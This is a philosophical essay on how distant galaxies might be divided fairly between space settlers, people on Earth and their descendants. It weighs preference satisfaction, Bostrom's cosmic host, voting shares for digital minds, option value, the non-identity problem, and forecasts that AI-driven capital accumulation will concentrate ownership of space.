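In *Why Preference Satisfaction Cannot Ground an Egalitarian Theory of Justice*, Schaller concludes that justice needs an objective standard of what people are entitled to. One of his reasons is sour grapes, and another is the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. Someone who has never had a claim to a galaxy might accept very little to go without one, while someone who had held such a claim since birth might refuse a large sum for it. The results of a survey of what galaxies are worth to people would therefore depend on who owned the galaxies at the time.

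His third reason is that some preferences are insatiable. If justice meant satisfying everyone's wants equally, people who always wanted more would get the most. Robeyns likewise notes that rich people get used to their wealth and raise their expectations. So it would be a mistake to assume that circumstances shape only small wants, since a millionaire who thinks he needs ten times as much may also have adapted to his situation.

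The survey evidence of limited wants partly avoids this problem, because Bain and Bongiorno asked about an ideal life instead of a realistic one, and unlimited wants were no rarer in poor countries. But they couldn't remove the influence of respondents' lives on Earth, where nobody has ever owned a galaxy.

Some people also want little because they have thought about it. Elster distinguishes the fox's unconscious adjustment from deliberately shaping one's wants, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A woman who wants to grow old near her family and her garden may understand exactly what a longer life in space would offer and still not want it. It would be insulting to tell her she would want a galaxy if she were less oppressed.

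The difference is easier to see when people have the option. Many Amish teenagers see something of modern life before they decide whether to join the church, and most of them do join. Those who leave can lose much of their community, so the choice isn't perfectly free. Their choice is still much better evidence than the contentment of someone who has never seen a car.

If people want only limited resources even after reflection, that does more to show that they can live well without galaxies than to justify excluding them. Offering everyone a share would still leave the settlers with almost everything if nearly everyone declined. The few who accepted would be those with the most to lose from exclusion.

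### Other claimants

These arguments mostly treat biological people as having a claim and the settlers as having to justify themselves. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) questions this. He thinks a "cosmic host" probably exists, made up of one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast or infinite universe, the programmers of a simulation we live in, or gods. Such beings might have norms, which he argues people would have both moral and selfish reasons to respect.

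He compares humanity to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train. If all the others have asked to keep the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it may still have a moral reason not to. He also mentions guests who follow the rules of a house and immigrants who obey laws they had no part in writing. He thinks it may be arrogant to insist that human norms must prevail at all costs, especially for a species that knows so little.

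Unlike the passenger, who can hear what the others want, people have heard nothing from the cosmic host. Bostrom concedes that people know little about cosmic norms. He suggests, among other things, that they preserve their options and their willingness to use resources for moral ends until they either receive direct information or become wiser. This would be a reason not to give all the galaxies irrevocably to anyone. A norm could also be only what the strongest party wants, in which case Pettit's objection to domination would apply to the host as well.

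The duty of humility applies to settlers as well as to people on Earth. Settlers who fill a billion galaxies according to their own plans impose their norms far more thoroughly than people on Earth who ask them to wait. If other civilisations already live in some of those galaxies, neither the settlers nor people on Earth have any right to divide those galaxies up.

Bostrom lists several ways in which influence might depend on numbers or power, including one vote per person, per country, per civilisation or per joule of energy. He says people shouldn't just pick the rule that seems fairest to them and insist on it. The rules would give very different results if, for example, 8.3 billion biological people in 193 countries, using 10 kilowatts each, shared their decisions with a trillion digital minds that formed a single country and used the rest of the Sun's output.

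| Rule | Biological people's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| One country, one vote | 99.5% |
| One civilisation, one vote | 50% |
| One person, one vote | 0.8% |
| One joule, one vote | one part in 5 trillion |

In the second row, the digital minds are a separate civilisation. If they are instead part of human civilisation, biological people have no separate vote.

One vote per person is the most familiar rule, but it assumes that people can't copy themselves. If digital minds already greatly outnumbered biological people and each made one copy, biological people's share of the vote would immediately fall by about half. Whoever designed the copies could also decide how they would vote. Giving each country one vote avoids this, but a country of a trillion digital minds would then have fewer votes than Liechtenstein and Monaco together. That is hard to justify if digital minds have feelings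 and interests. If they don't, they have no claim of their own, and their votes in effect belong to whoever built them.

Bostrom also thinks that human values are "quite resource-satiable", since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. He expects the host to care a lot about whether a newcomer is cooperative, and beings with limited wants find it easier to cooperate. Biological people could then concede most of space without losing much. But his example doesn't show that they would be content with none, because even the safe choice is a whole galaxy.

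### A right to a share and a right to take part

Money or other goods can make up for a lost share of cosmic resources. Someone who would have sold 2.4 galaxies for $60,000 has little to complain about if the settlers pay them that amount. It is harder to compensate people for losing a say in what happens to those resources. If a government cancelled an election and sent each voter a generous cheque, most people would still think it had taken something it had no right to take.

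If the trillion digital minds have equal rights, each person's equal share also falls, from 2.4 galaxies to about 0.02, or two billion stars. That would still be far more than a biological person could use, so recognising other claimants takes very little from people who want to live well near Earth.

Who has a claim to a say depends heavily on the kind of decision. The inhabitants of a distant galaxy have a far better claim to govern it than people on Earth, who will never live under its laws and whose instructions would arrive millions of years out of date. American colonists objected to paying taxes to a parliament in which they had no vote, and that parliament was only weeks away by ship. If Earth had a permanent right to rule the galaxies, their inhabitants could raise the same objection on a much larger scale.

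The decision to launch, by contrast, takes place in the Solar System, nobody can reverse it once the probes are out of reach, and it largely determines who will live in the galaxies and how. As far as anyone knows, nobody lives in those galaxies yet who could claim that the decision is theirs alone. So everyone alive at the time, biological or digital, has a good claim to take part in it.

Someone could make that claim without using the galaxies or being affected by what happens there. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, over torture. Belgium didn't have to show that the torture had harmed Belgians, because every country that has joined the treaty against torture has an interest in the others obeying it. Someone on Earth could similarly demand that every probe carry rules against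 torture, even if they didn't want any of the stars for themselves. It would be much harder for them to claim a right to decide what the settlers' cities look like.

Consulting everyone would take time, but on Ord's figures a century of discussion would lose the settlers only about 300 galaxies, far too little to justify refusing to wait. Bostrom worries that a long pause in AI development might become permanent. That is a real risk if people stop the research itself, but they could hold back the intergalactic probes without doing so.

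## Ethical arguments about descendants who might want more

Someone who wants nothing from other galaxies loses very little by giving up their own share. But if everyone alive gives up the galaxies permanently, they also decide for people not yet born, who may want different things and can't be asked.

### What later people might want

There may be far more people in the future, and they may live far longer. Either change could eventually use up the Solar System's fuel. They may also come to value things that nobody values now. Or they may choose to become digital, in which case a single mind could use a whole star.

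It is hard to predict what people will want. In a June 2026 interview with podcast host Patel, the economist Philip Trammell imagines someone in Mongolia centuries ago guessing how people would spend their money once machines did far more of the work. That person might have expected people to buy all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people found a huge range of new things to buy, and they still spend almost nothing on singers.

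Wrongly giving up a claim to a distant galaxy is also a worse mistake than wrongly keeping one. People can later drop a claim that nobody wants, but if they drop one that their grandchildren turn out to want, the grandchildren may never get it back. By then the galaxy may have inhabitants with a strong claim to stay, and they may have used much of its fuel. If the expansion of the universe has put the galaxy out of reach, nobody from Earth could get there even if the inhabitants offered to leave.

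### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when you know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a version of it in 1974 for decisions about whether to develop wild land.

Suppose a community on Earth has a claim to a galaxy, and settlers offer $100,000 for it. Settling the galaxy would cost $10 million. There is a 1% chance that the community's descendants will want the galaxy, in which case it would be worth $100 million to them. If they don't want it, they can still sell the claim for $100,000. All amounts are discounted for the wait.

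| Choice today | Average result |
|---|---|
| Sell the claim | $100,000 gain |
| Settle the galaxy now | $9 million loss |
| Keep the claim and decide later | $999,000 gain |

If the community had to choose today between selling the claim and settling the galaxy, it should sell. But it could also keep the claim, which is worth nearly ten times as much as selling because the descendants will spend the $10 million only if they want the galaxy. Even if protecting the claim cost another $100,000, keeping it would be the best choice as long as the chance of later demand was above about 0.11%.

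The result depends heavily on how future amounts are discounted. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 million in 500 years is worth less than a cent today. One reason for discounting is that the community could sell the claim, invest the money and leave its descendants a fortune. But returns of 5% can't continue for thousands of years, and the descendants could buy a galaxy only if somebody were willing to sell one. Many philosophers also think it is wrong to care less about people just because they will be born later.

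A reservation can be as small as one billionth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, which is 20 galaxies. If they are like the Milky Way, together they have about two trillion stars, or 240 for each person now alive. At the forum prices given earlier, all 20 would sell for between $5,000 and $500,000. Reserving more would do little to accommodate growth. If demand grew 1% a year, all 20 billion galaxies would last only about 2,100 years longer than the 20, even if travel took no time.

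The settlers would hardly notice the loss. Even if they wanted as many galaxies as possible, they should accept the reservation if it raised the chance of a peaceful agreement by more than one in a billion.

The choice of galaxies matters more than the exact number. A reserved galaxy near the edge of the reachable universe would soon be out of reach, so it would make more sense to reserve galaxies in the Local Group. Most of those are small, but Andromeda alone may have about a trillion stars. The stars would keep burning while unused, and those like the Sun would be dead in about ten billion years. If descendants might not want the reserve until much later, somebody would have to collect the fuel and store it for them.

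Reserving a billionth of these resources would do little for descendants who wanted as many galaxies as possible, because they would still lose nearly everything they cared about. It would protect people who might want a second star, a refuge or a new society, which are the wants that people alive today can most easily foresee.

### People who will never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If giving up the galaxies means that trillions of people are never born, nobody has lost anything, because those people never exist. Someone who holds this view can therefore reject the argument that people should keep the galaxies so that more humans can exist.

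The view that someone who never exists can't be deprived doesn't justify dismissing people who will be born anyway and then find that they have too little. It also removes one reason for settlers to object to reserving galaxies for biological humans. If 20 reserved galaxies stay empty, the digital minds that might have lived there never exist, so they aren't deprived.

Derek Parfit raised a harder problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm. A decision as large as a treaty about space would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive might owe their existence to that decision.

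A woman born in 2500 might have a comfortable life on Earth but long to found a colony around another star, which a treaty signed in 2100 forbids. Without the treaty, other people would have been born instead of her, so as long as her life is worth living, she can't say that the treaty made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Parfit discussed a community that uses up its resources, so that people live slightly better for a while and much worse for centuries afterwards. He thought there was a moral objection to this even if it made nobody who ever lived worse off. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. He never found a principle that satisfied him for cases where the numbers differ, and the settlement of space is certain to be such a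 case.

Some philosophers reply that you can wrong someone without making them worse off. Gregory Kavka described a couple who have a child only because a rich man has paid them to produce a slave for him. The child would not otherwise exist and may be glad to be alive, but the couple have still wronged him. The woman in 2500 has a life nothing like slavery, so she can't base a complaint on how bad it is. The reply helps her only if she had a right to a share of space, or a say in its use, that the treaty took away.

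Parfit's non-identity problem also doesn't arise for children who are already alive. If medicine ends ageing, a girl who is five when the treaty is signed could live to want a galaxy a million years later. Her existence didn't depend on the treaty, and she was too young to agree to it. Long lives therefore make it harder to justify giving up the galaxies by appealing to Parfit's problem.

### What parents may decide

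Parents routinely make lasting choices for their children. They choose a country, a language and often a religion, and they may sell a farm that has been in the family for generations. Hardly anyone thinks parents need permission from their unborn grandchildren to make these choices.

But the grandchildren can reverse most of these choices. The grandson of Irish emigrants can move to Ireland, learn Irish and buy a farm there. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults must hold some of children's rights in trust until the children are old enough to use them. Parents can violate such a right by closing off an important choice before the child can make it.

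Taken strictly, Feinberg's principle would make it impossible to raise anyone, because a child who spends an hour practicing violin can't spend that hour learning to swim. A more sensible test is how much a choice closes off and how easily the parents could have avoided it. Giving up all distant space closes off a great deal. Reserving one billionth of it would avoid much of the harm with almost no sacrifice, so refusing to do even that would be hard to justify.

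Parents who give up their own claims bind only their own family, but a treaty in which a majority gives up everyone's claims also binds the children of people who voted against it.

Keeping a reservation forever lets past generations control later ones. If nobody could ever sell the 20 galaxies, people in a million years might be stuck with an asset they didn't want while their neighbours badly needed it. Each generation could instead be allowed to lease the galaxies for a limited time and spend the rent, but not sell them. This would work for machines that collect energy but would work badly for homes, since nobody should evict a trillion people because a lease has run out.

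### A right to leave

The settlers could promise to take in anyone from Earth who wanted to join them, instead of reserving galaxies. No galaxy would have to stay empty, and the settlers would need to make room only for people who came. The promise would stay useful for a very long time, because galaxies move out of reach slowly.

A right to leave is worth little without a right to live somewhere else. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country and return to their own, but it gives other countries no general duty to let them in. The settlers would have to accept newcomers, give them energy and somewhere to live, and treat them as equals under the law. Otherwise, someone who left Earth would still depend on the settlers' goodwill.

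This would suit people who chose to become digital, or who wanted to live for as long as physics allowed, since they could travel as data and would be joining others like themselves. It would suit biological people less well, because after an extremely difficult journey they might arrive in a civilisation with nothing they could breathe. A group that wanted to farm, raise children and live under its own laws would need a place of its own, which a reservation would provide.

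A reserve near home combined with a right to join the settlers would protect more people than either would alone. The right should include a way back for as long as distance allows, since someone who becomes digital at twenty may regret it at two hundred. Neither arrangement helps descendants who want to stay on Earth and have other galaxies left wild, or free of suffering. They would need rules that bind the settlers from the start.

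### How the patient could inherit everything

People could also lose distant space without agreeing to give it up. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that once machines can replace human workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to the heirs of the richest and most patient investors, unless governments prevent it. Patel expects this to include all the galaxies.

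Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to swing them, so when the rich built more machines, the return on machines fell and wages rose. Owners of capital in developed countries have historically received only 20% to 40% of national income. But if robots can do the workers' jobs too, extra robots are useful without extra workers, and the robot owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

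People would enter this economy with very unequal amounts of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own inexpensive homes, which don't help build robots. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest ever recorded in any country is 0.63.

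Differences in saving would then widen the gap. The table shows three people and their heirs in an economy where capital earns 10% a year after inflation and nobody earns wages. Each person leaves everything to a single heir.

| Starting wealth | Share of income saved | Spending in the first year | Wealth after 100 years | Yearly spending after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 90% | $100,000 | $55 billion | $550 million |
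| $1 million | 50% | $50,000 | $131 million | $6.6 million |
| $1 million | 0% | $100,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |

The rich would probably also earn higher returns. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and small investors mostly can't buy into them. Large investors can pay for the research needed to judge a company whose value lies in secret technology. Today, founders who start with little sometimes become richer than people with old fortunes, but that would stop once the entrepreneurs were AIs that somebody already owned.

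Inheritance would matter more without wages. Today, a man whose father gambled away the family's money can still get a job and save. If he couldn't earn wages, he would have only what his parents gave him, so one reckless heir could ruin a family permanently. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to respond with trusts that stop descendants from spending too fast.

One possible objection is that great fortunes have often shrunk. In the interview, Trammell says heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Patel adds that before index funds it was very hard to invest in the whole economy, so even careful heirs could miss the few companies that grew. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that people will keep accumulating wealth. He points out that tycoons used to build libraries, and that most people want wealth partly to be admired. But he has no answer to the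 suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough. If some people always want more capital, they will save more than everyone else and eventually own most of it, so people with limited wants would lose their influence over the economy.

### The proposed tax and the replies

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps on top of a payment to every baby. They admit that a capital tax would slow growth, and that owners would move their capital to wherever the tax was lower, possibly into space. They also suggest that governments might have to limit how fast poorer people can spend their capital, because their heirs will depend on it forever. This limit is the same idea as a reservation that one generation can't sell.

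The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the tax in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He shows that workers' share of income falls to zero only if machines can replace them perfectly or capital keeps growing forever. Capital grows forever only if its return always exceeds its yearly loss of value plus the return savers demand for waiting. Fast progress makes old machines obsolete, so AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year. If savers also want 3%, the return would have to stay above 33% however many machines there were. Otherwise, the owners' share might stop at 70% or 80%.

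If Albrecht is right, descendants without capital could still earn a living. But his argument is about how income divides between owners and workers, and it doesn't rule out capital collecting in a few families. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey concluded that if capital has stopped growing and some families are permanently more patient than others, the patient ones would end up with all of it. The return on capital would fall until it was just enough for them to keep what they had, and too low to persuade anyone else to save.

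Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. If every country taxed capital, owners couldn't avoid the tax by moving their capital, but they could save less. Fewer machines would then get built, and during the decades when people still had jobs, their wages would fall. Trammell and Patel mention a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, which wouldn't discourage saving. It would support people who owned nothing, but it would leave the capital, and therefore the galaxies, with the same few families.

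Other writers question whether anyone should mind. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the machines. He also expects people to keep paying for things made by other people. Imas describes an experiment in which people paid much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by an AI, though the human's print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that such goods weaken the simplest argument that labour's share of income will collapse. Descendants with no savings might therefore live quite well by selling human-made goods or performances to the heirs of people who saved.

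In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. If he had a thousand times what he has now, and neither he nor the people he loves aged or died, he would happily let others own galaxies. Like Alexander, he thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. He can give up his own claim for these reasons, but he can't know that his descendants would feel the same.

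Zvi also thinks Trammell and Patel have overlooked the most likely owners, AIs that invest for themselves, whose wealth could outgrow every human fortune. The descendants of people who save little would then be shut out by AIs instead of by other families. He also points out that if hardly anyone dies, there will be few inheritances to tax. Few people would inherit anything either, so those born late could have very little unless their parents gave them money while alive.

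### What modest families would leave behind

Modest spending doesn't ruin a family's position in this model. The people in the first and last rows of the table both spend $100,000 in the first year, but the first has $900,000 left over, which compounds unless they give it away, and the last has nothing left. A contented billionaire therefore becomes a patient investor almost by accident, unlike a contented person with an ordinary fortune.

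The last person's heirs would not be poor by ordinary standards, and cheap robots might let them live better on $100,000 than anyone does now. But they would become poorer if the family grew. If every couple had three children and left them equal inheritances, each descendant would have about $300,000 and an income of $30,000 after three generations.

They would also lose any chance of buying resources in space. Suppose the price of a galaxy starts in the forum's range of $250 to $25,000 and rises in line with the largest fortune in the table. After a century it would be between $1.4 million and $138 million. Someone with $1 million could buy at least 40 galaxies now, but their heirs couldn't afford one.

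That is a strong reason to set up any reservation early and to keep it out of the market. Dividing space into equal shares that people could sell would protect these families for about one generation, because people who want little have good reason to sell. Taxing the galaxies' owners later wouldn't reliably help either. Zvi asks how anyone would collect a tax on a galaxy, and no payment from beyond the point of no return could reach Earth. The settlers would have to compensate people on Earth before leaving, by agreeing not to take some of the galaxies.
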